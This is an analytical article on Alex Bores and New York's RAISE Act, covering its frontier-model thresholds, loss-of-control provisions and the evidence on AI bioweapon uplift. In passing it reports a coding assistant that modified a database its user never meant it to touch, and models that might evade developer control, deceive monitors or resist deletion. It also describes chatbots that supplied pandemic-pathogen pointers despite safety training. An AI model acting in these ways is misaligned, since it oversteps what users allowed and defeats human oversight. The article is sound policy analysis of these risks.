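# Alex Bores on catastrophic AI risk, loss of control and frontier capabilities

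## Who Alex Bores is and how he first framed AI risk, to early 2025

Alex Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who represents part of the East Side of Manhattan. He wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), a state law on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. He introduced it in March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Bores studied industrial and labor relations at Cornell University and later earned a master's degree in computer science, specializing in machine learning. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. He started there as a data scientist and eventually led much of its work for civilian federal agencies. He then joined a couple of startups, and in 2022 he won an open Assembly seat. In 2026 he ran for Congress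 on a platform centered largely on AI policy and lost the Democratic primary (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein 2026).

Few legislators have a background like this, but Bores said in The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026) that generative AI played no part in his Palantir work. The company then regarded AI as a marketing layer on top of its real job of getting an agency's scattered data into one usable form. So when he took up catastrophic risk, he had training in machine learning but had never worked at a laboratory that builds large models. He is open about this limit, and said "I don't claim to be the foremost safety researcher" to the podcast host Nathan Labenz in the spring of 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*.

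### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers have used the size of the training effort as a stand-in: how much arithmetic the computers do while the model learns, and what that computing costs. The main definition in the 2025 bill, which the New York State Senate published, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a computing cost above $100 million. For scale, outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 10^25, a tenth of the threshold. In June 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the bill in *RTFB: The RAISE Act* (2025) and thought that only one existing model, xAI's Grok 3, was likely to be over the line. (Bores sometimes says 10^26 "parameters" in interviews. Parameters are the adjustable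 numbers inside a model, and no model has anywhere near that many. The bill counts operations.)

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a large model on examples and feedback, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and then test the result, so the model may still not behave as they wanted. If the mismatch is bad enough and the system capable enough, this could lead to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that his research addresses how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will one day be more powerful than they are (Russell 2023, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). The New York bill requires developers to test whether a model could "evade the control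 of its large developer or user" in a way that raises the risk of disaster.

The worry about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is that someone who wants to kill many people could use a model to fill the gaps in their own knowledge. The model may do exactly what that user intends, so making models more obedient to users would make this problem worse, though it is more or less what one wants against loss of control. Bores has been concerned with both dangers from the start, and because he often mentions them together, it helps to distinguish them when reading him.

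### Before the bill

His earlier work on AI dealt with more familiar problems. NewDEAL Leaders' *New York Assembly Member Alex Bores Announced Legislative Effort for Digital Labelling* describes his campaign for C2PA, an industry standard that attaches an edit history to a photo or recording so that people can spot deepfakes. He also sponsored a consumer protection bill on AI. In September 2024 he went on a state politics radio program to discuss a recent hearing on AI regulation and a bill he was drafting, according to Capitol Pressroom's *Assembly considers artificial intelligence regulations* (2024).

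By January 2025, MIT Technology Review had an unpublished draft of the RAISE Act. Its article survives in a Government Technology reprint, *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. Bores told the magazine, "We're not talking about any model that exists right now." He meant future systems at "the edge of what we can build and what we understand," which he said carried risk. This was a modest claim, since he gave no date or probability and the danger he described came as much from ignorance as from any known ability of the models. He said something similar that spring, telling Labenz that, as best he could tell, no current product reached the level of harm that the bill addresses.

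### Three questions

In the Labenz interview, Bores said he sorts concerns about AI, and the bills that address them, by whether the outlook is optimistic or pessimistic, whether the matter is short term or long term, and whether it concerns one use of AI or the model in general.

Bores uses "short term" for harms that are definitely here already, such as discrimination or violations of privacy. Long-term concerns are those that may not have arrived, or are only starting to, and that require thinking about where things are heading. He said most of his colleagues' AI bills are pessimistic and short term, some aimed at a particular use and some at models generally. He placed the RAISE Act in the long-term group. The act also covers the whole model, since it puts duties on the company that trains a frontier model, whatever a customer later does with it. Most state AI bills regulate particular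 uses and the businesses that deploy AI for them.

Bores told Labenz that he chose to work on long-term risks because fewer legislators were working on them and there were important steps to take. He did not say they matter more than present risks. Nor was he responding to pressure from voters. He thought AI probably wouldn't be near the top of a poll of his district's concerns, while the cost of living, public safety and schools would. But when he mentioned his background in conversation, people tended to thank him and say they were terrified and had no idea what anyone should do.

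The January article quotes two outsiders whose views differ from Bores's on these points. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the bill's focus on long-term over short-term harms. She said that defining critical harm only by the worst outcomes of the most advanced models overlooks workplace surveillance, injuries from work speeds set by algorithms, and the strain data centers put on local power grids. A spokesperson for Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, declined to comment on an unpublished bill but said that rules generally work better when they address particular applications rather than whole classes of model.

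Bores has a decent answer to Brennan, since he was sponsoring separate bills on present harms and never offered this bill as a complete program. Hugging Face's general point is harder to answer. A model that can help design a pathogen has that ability before anyone picks an application for it, which favors regulating the model itself. But such rules need a test for which models they cover, and the size of a training run is a crude one.

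Bores described himself as "short term bullish, long term kind of wary" about AI. He agreed with Labenz that existing tools could do far more good than they do, especially in education and government services, and said he uses AI every day. He once spent four hours on hold with a government agency while searching online for the answer himself. He thinks a decent chatbot would have got him out of the queue and let someone who needed a human through sooner. He worries about what comes next if research goes ahead without guardrails. Because this worry concerns models that nobody has built, rather than those whose effects people can already observe, evidence that today's AI is useful or harmless does little to change his long-term view.

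### What he says moved him to legislate

On The Ezra Klein Show in April 2026, Klein asked Bores what he and his co-sponsors had been seeing when they worked on the bill. Bores said that AI was developing very fast and that the industry itself was warning about what was coming. Many executives had signed a letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war and, he said, perhaps promoted a pause. He said many companies had also made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House as a first step toward binding federal rules, which never came. Companies had told lawmakers that they could accept safety standards but would cut corners if their competitors did, and Bores took this as a request for a minimum standard.

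The letter in this account seems to combine two documents. The first is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published in March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than a thousand people signed early on, including Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

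Those three did sign the second document, a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released at the end of May 2023. *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence* (2023) reproduces the statement, in which the signatories held that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority," alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this one too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him for work on neural networks. The statement does not call for a pause or any other policy, and it does not claim that the risk from AI is as large as the risk from nuclear war.

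The mix-up matters little to the core of Bores's argument. When he says the industry raised the alarm, he is relying on the fact that the leaders of the main laboratories signed a warning about extinction, which they did. But a listener could wrongly conclude that the same executives had asked to be stopped. The people who wanted a pause were mostly outside the leading companies, and a legislator who cites them is taking one side of an argument among experts. Bores was also speaking from memory three years later. In March 2025 he had cited the pause letter in writing and correctly described it as a call for a pause.

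Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Palantir, joined that September. The companies promised, among other things, to have their systems tested internally and externally before release, including for biological and cyber risks, and to protect the models from theft. They said the commitments would last until regulation on substantially the same matters came into force, so Bores is right that the companies made them in anticipation of binding rules. The closest the federal government came to such rules was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, about six weeks before Bores introduced his bill.

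Bores also relied on this history for his main argument that the bill would be a light burden. He told Labenz that its central duties largely matched what the companies had already promised to do.

### SB 1047 and the drafts

The bill was modeled on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill carried by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers of frontier models to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. It passed the legislature by wide margins. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, along with Nancy Pelosi and other congressional Democrats, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

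Bores says a draft of the New York bill was in circulation from about July or August 2024, before California's SB 1047 was vetoed. He started with the public criticism of the California bill and says he accepted probably 95 percent of it. He sent a draft to five or six major laboratories and asked them to criticize it and mark their red lines, then sent a new version to five or six in December. He estimates that he incorporated about 90 percent of the industry's feedback.

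Those percentages are his own and should be taken loosely, but the changes are real. He dropped the public computing cluster and the new state board that would have updated California's definitions. He exempted universities doing academic research. He also dropped the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch." The industry group Tech:NYC had attacked it in *What New York Can Learn from California's AI Safety Bill Failure* as extremely burdensome and a sign that regulators did not understand the technology. Other critics had said the requirement would hurt open-source developers, who cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded, although SB 1047 did have an exemption for this.

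Giving up the kill switch was a real concession, and a slightly odd one for a legislator worried about AI escaping human control. The power to stop a model was the provision in SB 1047 that most directly addressed that worry.

The thresholds Bores kept are evidence against the 95 percent figure. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) notes that the bill used the same thresholds as the final version of SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million. The threshold had been one of the main complaints about SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics argued that without a way to bring in other measures as the technology changed, the law could catch routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

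Bores partly addressed this after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew worldwide attention with a cheap and capable model and OpenAI accused it of training on ChatGPT's output. Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one is called knowledge distillation, and Bores added a clause that counts a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. By his own reading, the clause would not have covered the DeepSeek model that prompted it, because the OpenAI model it was distilled from was below 10^26 operations. The clause also would not cover a small model that became dangerous through some other efficiency, without distillation from a frontier model.

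The finished bill appeared on March 5, 2025, with a memo in which Bores was much blunter than he had been in January. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill* reports that he listed "massive cyber attacks, or even human extinction" among the risks of AI. He cited the pause letter and a 2023 survey. By his summary, a third to a half of the top AI researchers surveyed gave a 10 percent chance that an AI system could go rogue and imperil humanity. He wrote that 10 percent might seem modest in other settings but was unacceptable when extinction was at stake. He said the bill "just tries to reduce the chance" that AI, "intentionally or unintentionally ..."

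The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since the worse an outcome is, the smaller the probability that justifies precautions against it. The 10 percent figure is much less reliable, because a survey like this measures what researchers believe, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction to check those beliefs against. But the argument also works at 1 percent, or even 0.1 percent, because a written safety plan would still look like a small burden. Bores presented it as one, comparing it in the same memo to what New York already requires of daycare centers.

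## How the RAISE Act defined critical harm, 2025 to 2026

The RAISE Act had three main versions: the bill that Bores introduced in March 2025, the one that both houses passed that June, and the replacement that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026. Bores based the main requirements of the 2025 versions on "critical harm." Both required developers to plan against it, test for it and report signs of it, and prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of it.

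The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property. A frontier model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" and doing something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

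The definition leaves out many harms, including loneliness and job losses caused by chatbots, however many people they affect. When Bores and Labenz went through the bill on The Cognitive Revolution in May 2025, they agreed that it stayed out of people's private relationships with AI.

### Weapons and crimes

The word "materially" matters most for weapons. Bores told Labenz that a developer would not be liable if its chatbot gave him the same high-level overview of how to build a nuclear weapon that he could get from Google. He wanted the law to cover models that make a real difference to how much harm a person can do, compared with what they could do without the model. Researchers call this difference uplift.

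Bores's example is easy because a general overview doesn't bring anyone close to building a bomb. A harder case would be a model that combines scattered public papers into working instructions and then helps a novice when a step fails. Even if every fact were already online, that help would not be, so by Bores's test it should count.

An attack with a weapon also involves a human attacker, so the bill had to define when the developer shares responsibility. The March version, published by the New York State Senate, required only that the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the attacker to do the harm. The June version set a much higher bar for holding the developer responsible. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them, and reasonable precautions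 had to be able to prevent or reduce the harm. Hardly anyone thinks a bioterror attack is the probable result of releasing a given model, so a developer could have argued that almost no such attack counted.

Labenz called the other kind of event "automated crime." Bores liked the term and said he would start using it. The March text required only that the model act with "limited human intervention." Bores explained that a determined person can manipulate a model into breaking some obscure law, and he did not want to hold developers responsible for that. He had in mind a model that does most of the work itself when someone simply tells it to do something.

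By that account, the crime clause covers a fraudster who instructs a model to rob thousands of people. It also covers a model that does the same without anyone's instructions, so the definition includes loss of control, but only when it results in serious harm. A model that copied itself to outside servers and resisted deletion would not have caused critical harm if it hurt no one and cost no one much money.

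Two other parts of the bill dealt with that situation. Between March and June, Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, added a duty to test whether a model could evade the control of its developer or user. Both versions also required developers to report "safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours. These included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), a critical failure of controls, unauthorized use, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user."

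Labenz thought coding assistants probably met this last description all the time. A friend's assistant had run into an obstacle, tried another way around it and modified a database the friend never meant to touch. Bores replied that an incident counts only if it increases the risk of critical harm. If an employee forgets to log out and a janitor sees some code, the company does not have to report it, but it does if China steals the code. The report could be very short, and Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, wrote a two-sentence sample.

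I think this was the bill's most useful provision on loss of control, because it could have alerted the state to warning signs before anyone was hurt.

The RAISE Act relied on companies to judge their own incidents, and a company racing its competitors has reasons to decide that a strange event was minor.

### Which models counted

The bill covered models over the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, as well as any model distilled from one of them at a cost of more than $5 million. A company became a "large developer" once it had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. Bores said a company could qualify with one very large model or about 20 distilled ones.

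The distillation clause was Bores's response to DeepSeek. He told Labenz that without it, the law would cover the companies that reach a capability first but not those, especially overseas, that copy it cheaply and introduce similar risks. A foreign company would be covered if it offered its model in New York, for instance through an app store.

Bores guessed that the bill applied to fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more. If Mowshowitz was right that only Grok 3 had exceeded the bill's threshold, it applied only to xAI on the day it passed.

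The RAISE Act also covered models that a company used only in-house. Its definition of "deploy" begins with "to use a frontier model" and exempts only uses such as training and evaluation. Mowshowitz took the word to mean giving outsiders access, but Bores confirmed that it included internal use and said he thought more of the risk was now coming from there. This matters for loss of control because a laboratory's staff may work with a powerful model for months before the public sees it.

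### Why 100 deaths

Bores told Labenz that the threshold of 100 deaths was "part of the compromise." He defended it mainly by saying that the board of any public company should be comfortable with a policy of not causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He believed that no product had yet reached that level, so he did not expect the bill to restrict anything companies were already doing.

In the Assembly debate before the June vote, Jacob Blumencranz asked what would happen if a model brought down a plane with 87 people on board, compared with one carrying 110. Bores answered that ordinary liability law already deals with harm after the fact. He said the number in the bill only identified the extreme cases that developers must plan for in advance, and that any number is a choice. His answer is fair, because a developer cannot plan for a disaster that kills 110 people without also planning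 for one that kills 87, so the exact figure makes little difference to the precautions.

Labenz had the opposite worry, that the threshold was low. About 100 people die on American roads every day. Bores replied that the bill counts only deaths from a weapon of mass destruction or an automated crime, which do not happen every day. One could add that the road figure covers every car and driver in the country, while the bill concerns harm from a single company's model.

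### The release ban and unreasonable risk

The strongest provision prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Bores defended it by comparison with tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes cause cancer and denied it in public, and oil companies, which knew for decades that their products were changing the climate. He wanted to stop an AI company from doing the same. A company would decide on its tests ahead of time, when it was not under commercial pressure. If its own tests then showed a massive risk, it should not release the model, even if it was two months behind a competitor. (He was quick to add that he was not comparing the use of AI to smoking.)

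The analogy supports a narrower rule than the one in the bill. Bores was describing a company that hides or ignores what it knows, but the ban did not mention the company's own findings. The attorney general could therefore have sued on the grounds that a model posed an unreasonable risk, even if it had passed every test its developer ran. Tobacco companies also had evidence from people who were already sick, while an AI developer would have to judge the risk of a disaster that had never happened, using tests that may not reveal everything a model can do.

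How likely does the disaster have to be? Labenz got at this with some arithmetic. Suppose that releasing a model brings a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

Even if a developer were 99.999 percent sure that its model would not lead to such a pandemic, the expected toll would equal the certain death of 100 people. Labenz doubted that anyone could give that assurance about systems whose behavior their own makers often cannot explain.

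The bill's threshold applies to the size of the event if it happens, not to its expected toll, so it is a coincidence that this model's expected toll is also 100 deaths. A pandemic that kills 10 million is far above the threshold at any probability. A 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills exactly 100 people is also a risk of critical harm, although its expected toll is only a thousandth of one death. The bill relied on the word "unreasonable" to distinguish between these cases.

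Bores did not offer a probability, and he called his own answer "totally unsatisfying." He said the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do because it cannot spell out every duty, and AI changes too fast for a detailed list of tests to stay useful. American courts have some experience judging what is reasonable. Under one well-known approach to negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. Labenz's pandemic would then weigh as heavily as 100 certain deaths, and expensive precautions would be reasonable. But applying the formula requires a probability, and nobody has a good estimate for an engineered pandemic.

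Critics of the bill criticized this vagueness. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that state agencies would make nearly every important decision about which risks justify action, with little role for the legislature or the public. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society made the point more mildly, saying that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable," a common issue with laws.

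Singh's description is closer to the June text. That bill gave no agency the power to write rules. The attorney general would have had to sue a company, and a judge would have decided the case. Still, a company would not have known in advance what would count as a violation. Bores told Labenz that he was getting about as many requests for more detail as for less, and took this as a sign that he had the balance about right. This is weak evidence, since both groups could have had valid complaints.

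Bores had also counted on outside audits as a second check. He said companies would largely be evaluating themselves, but an auditor would examine whether they had followed their plans. He called these audits "really core to the bill," and the March text required one every year. The bill that passed in June no longer included the audits. It also dropped the protections for whistleblowers, which his office said New York labor law mostly covered already. These cuts made the bill even more dependent on the reasonableness standard.

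### Open-weight models

Some developers, such as Meta, have published the weights of their models so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Bores said the bill was neutral on this. Companies could keep a model on their own servers and monitor it, offer risky features only to customers they had vetted, or publish the weights, as long as they accounted for the risk of their choice.

Labenz replied that a neutral rule still makes open release harder. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it cannot stop others from training the refusals away once the weights are public. Changing a model's behavior can be very cheap. Labenz had played a small part in a research project that spent about $25 training an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model became malicious on unrelated subjects. He expected that within a year or so Meta might have a model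 it could not show was safe enough to publish.

Bores answered by asking whether there is any capability that people should not publish, such as the ability to produce powerful bioweapons. Anyone who says yes accepts that there is a limit, and he was only asking companies to declare theirs. He also said he did not think the bill would change what companies do, because none of them wants to cause 100 deaths.

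The first answer is good, but the second undercuts his own argument for the ban, that companies under pressure will cut corners even when they would rather not. If he is right about the pressure, the ban would sometimes stop a release, and open-weight models would be the most likely to be stopped because their developers have the fewest ways to control them afterward. That may be the right result, but it would hurt open development. Bores came closer to admitting this when he said that he did not want to shut down the open ecosystem and that legislators could change the law if it started to do so.

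### What Governor Hochul changed

The bill passed by large margins, but in New York the governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it. Bores had told Labenz that these "chapter amendments" were an advantage because they gave everyone another six months to fix details as the technology changed. In December 2025 Hochul used the process to propose replacing almost the whole text with SB 53, the frontier model law California had passed that fall.

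Bores was furious and told Fox News that "AI oligarchs want to take over our safety, our workforce and our minds." He said they had already bought the White House and were trying to buy statehouses. The two sides then negotiated, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the result as essentially the California law with a few changes to strengthen it. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and the replacement on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

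The bill texts and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) give the main differences:

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final New York law | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
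| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | Not covered as such | Not covered as such |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Required outside audits | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

The final law is less strict than its lower death threshold suggests. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces critical harm with "catastrophic risk," which must involve a single incident. The crime clause now covers only murder, assault, extortion, theft and cyberattacks. Because the release ban is gone, the threshold no longer affects whether a company may release a model, only what the company must assess and write about.

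Part of the tobacco principle survives, because the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety plan. A company that promises not to release a model that fails a certain test has to keep that promise, but the law does not require it to make one. A $1 million fine is also trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

The revenue test also undoes much of what Bores did to address DeepSeek. As Route Fifty points out, AI companies can raise billions from investors while earning very little, and Chinese developers generally have lower revenue.

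The final law handles loss of control better than Bores's bill in one respect. It lists "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as its own kind of catastrophic event, so what the model did no longer has to match a crime. The law also makes explicit the public-information rule that Bores illustrated with Google, which applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

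The final law made incident reporting worse, even though the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline. A theft of model weights or a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The one clear exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bores's own example of something a company must report was China stealing a model's weights, but that theft would not be reportable if nobody had yet been hurt.

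Bores presented the deal as a victory. He told Route Fifty that the sponsors had moved the law beyond SB 53 and proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but a first step. The law does go further on the reporting deadline and by creating a state office to oversee it, which can write further rules, but on the release ban it matches California's law. Bores had already described the RAISE Act as a beginning a month before the signing, saying in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025) that he would consider it a failure if the act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

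Illinois also had a frontier AI law by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the oversight office had opened registration for large developers. Hochul had said in September, when she announced the office's first full-time hire, that the state could also require an AI "kill switch," according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). None of the three versions of the RAISE Act contains such a requirement.

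## The evidence he cited on bioweapons, cyberattacks and competition, 2025

Between the RAISE Act's passage in June 2025 and its signing that December, Bores and his co-sponsor Gounardes tried to convince the public that the dangers the bill addressed were real, drawing much of their evidence from the companies they wanted to regulate.

### Warnings from the industry

*Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts. It quoted a list of possible harms from near-future systems that included biological attacks and "society losing control over general-purpose AI." It also cited OpenAI's safety report on its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI had found that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being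 able to help novices.

Gounardes issued that release alone, but Bores joined him on July 31 in a statement that quoted the same expert report. The passage they quoted makes the experts sound more united than they were. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, and his co-authors wrote that some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others expected harm to whole societies within a few years.

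The joint statement *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) responded to remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman said that OpenAI kept trying to "flash the warning lights" and that the world was not taking it seriously. He was speaking at a Federal Reserve conference on July 22, where he also warned about fraud with cloned voices, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*. Gounardes and Bores replied that Altman was right, that the time to regulate was now, and that he and other AI leaders "are making the case for us."

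Altman's remark supports their argument less well in context. News From The States reports that he was describing foreign adversaries who use superhuman AI to design a bioweapon, attack the power grid or rob financial institutions, while the United States has no comparable AI to defend itself. Someone who shares that fear could easily conclude that American companies should develop AI faster.

Still, it makes sense to quote developers in this way, because a company has something to lose by admitting that its product might help someone build a weapon. That makes the admission more credible than the same claim from a campaigner, though skeptics answer that these warnings also advertise how powerful the product is. But the admission doesn't show which law would reduce the danger, and an executive who believes that AI makes bioweapons easier to build can still think New York's bill is a bad response.

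By mid-2026 the executives had moved closer to Bores's position on this. That June, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. They warned that AI systems already outperform virologists with doctorates on many questions.

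### The MIT and Science studies

In the fall of 2025, Transformer published Bores's opinion article *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. In it, he wrote that research in the journal Science shows AI models can help non-experts "understand how to manufacture risky pathogens." He added that MIT students without science backgrounds had used chatbots to identify pandemic-capable viruses, and ways to acquire them, in under an hour.

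The MIT claim comes from *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), which describes a single class exercise. Students and instructors without scientific training split into three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour to ask its choice of 2023 chatbots, including GPT-4, for help causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens, outlined how laboratories produce such viruses, and pointed the groups to published protocols and suppliers. The models' safety training did little to stop this. The chatbots refused only occasionally, and one group received no refusals.

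Soice and colleagues acknowledge that this was a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment. They did not repeat prompts or keep detailed records, and no comparison group used a search engine alone, so the exercise cannot show how much the chatbots added. The students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, which would have helped them ask good questions, and nobody tried any laboratory work. The researchers concluded that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics." They thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to start a pandemic, but they attributed this mainly to limited public knowledge about which viruses could, and they expected the danger to grow as scientists learned more.

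Bores's sentence about the exercise is close to accurate, though "pandemic-capable" is somewhat stronger than "potential," and the groups took the full hour. A few lines later, after some examples of hacking, he overreaches by writing that these scenarios "are playing out today." People were using AI in cyberattacks by then, but nobody had used it to start a pandemic.

The study also supports the general aim of his bill more than the bill itself. It proposed that outside experts evaluate models before release, that developers remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and that DNA suppliers screen every order. By the time the bill passed in June, it no longer required outside audits, and it never covered DNA orders.

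The source of the Science claim is harder to identify because Bores's wording does not specify the research, and neither of the likely candidates quite fits. According to MIT News, Science reporter Robert F. Service covered a warning by Kevin Esvelt, the senior author of the MIT exercise, that AI could help someone with no science background order a dangerous virus. This matches what Bores says about non-experts, but it is a news story about the same classroom exercise. If it was his source, he presented one piece of evidence as two.

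Science also published a study in October 2025 on the software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), from AIChE, the professional society for chemical engineers, reports that the researchers used three open protein-design models to generate 76,080 genetic sequences meant to mimic 72 natural proteins of concern, mostly toxins. According to Microsoft, whose chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, led the work, some designs could get past the screening, and the team then helped strengthen the software. The study is original research and a real warning, but it tested only what specialists could do with specialist tools.

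### Do chatbots help novices in the laboratory?

A much better test of non-experts came out in February 2026, too late for Bores's article. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human help on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

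Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Models often gave wrong answers on the more technical steps, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

But with so few successes, the trial could not rule out a sizable effect in either direction. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so this looks like a modest benefit that rarely led to completing a task.

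The benefit is much larger for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, and often brought them close to or past experts. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 survey of the evidence.

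Bores's claim that AI can help non-experts "understand" how to make pathogens is defensible as worded. The evidence that AI helps them make a pathogen is much weaker, at least for models from mid-2025. Models have improved greatly since then, and the trial cannot show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

The developers have had trouble judging this too. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, the same phrase it had used for weaker models that April. Transformer also reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with its stricter protections but admitted it was unsure what its test results meant for real attacks. When experts tried to get biological help from Google's and Anthropic's models in exercises, the models generally sped up experts but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic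 judgment.

Testing also takes so long that results are often out of date by the time lawmakers see them. More than 50 specialists met in Washington in June 2025 to discuss AI and biology, and one pointed out that research shaping policy that year dated from 2024 and used models from 2022. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the meeting's organizers advised policymakers to avoid overconfidence in either direction.

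### How likely experts think an attack is

The highest recent estimates come from a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026. The researchers put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 percent, even with efforts to reduce the risk. They gave the same estimate for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Without those efforts, the figures rose above 20 percent.

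"Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is 10,000 times the death threshold and 100 times the damage threshold in Bores's bill. If the estimates are roughly right, the chance of an event that meets his threshold must be higher. The categories cover several kinds of harm, and a very expensive cyberattack could meet the definition without killing anyone, so the 12 percent is not the chance of a million deaths from a bioweapon. Axios itself called an AI-assisted pandemic plausible but not likely.

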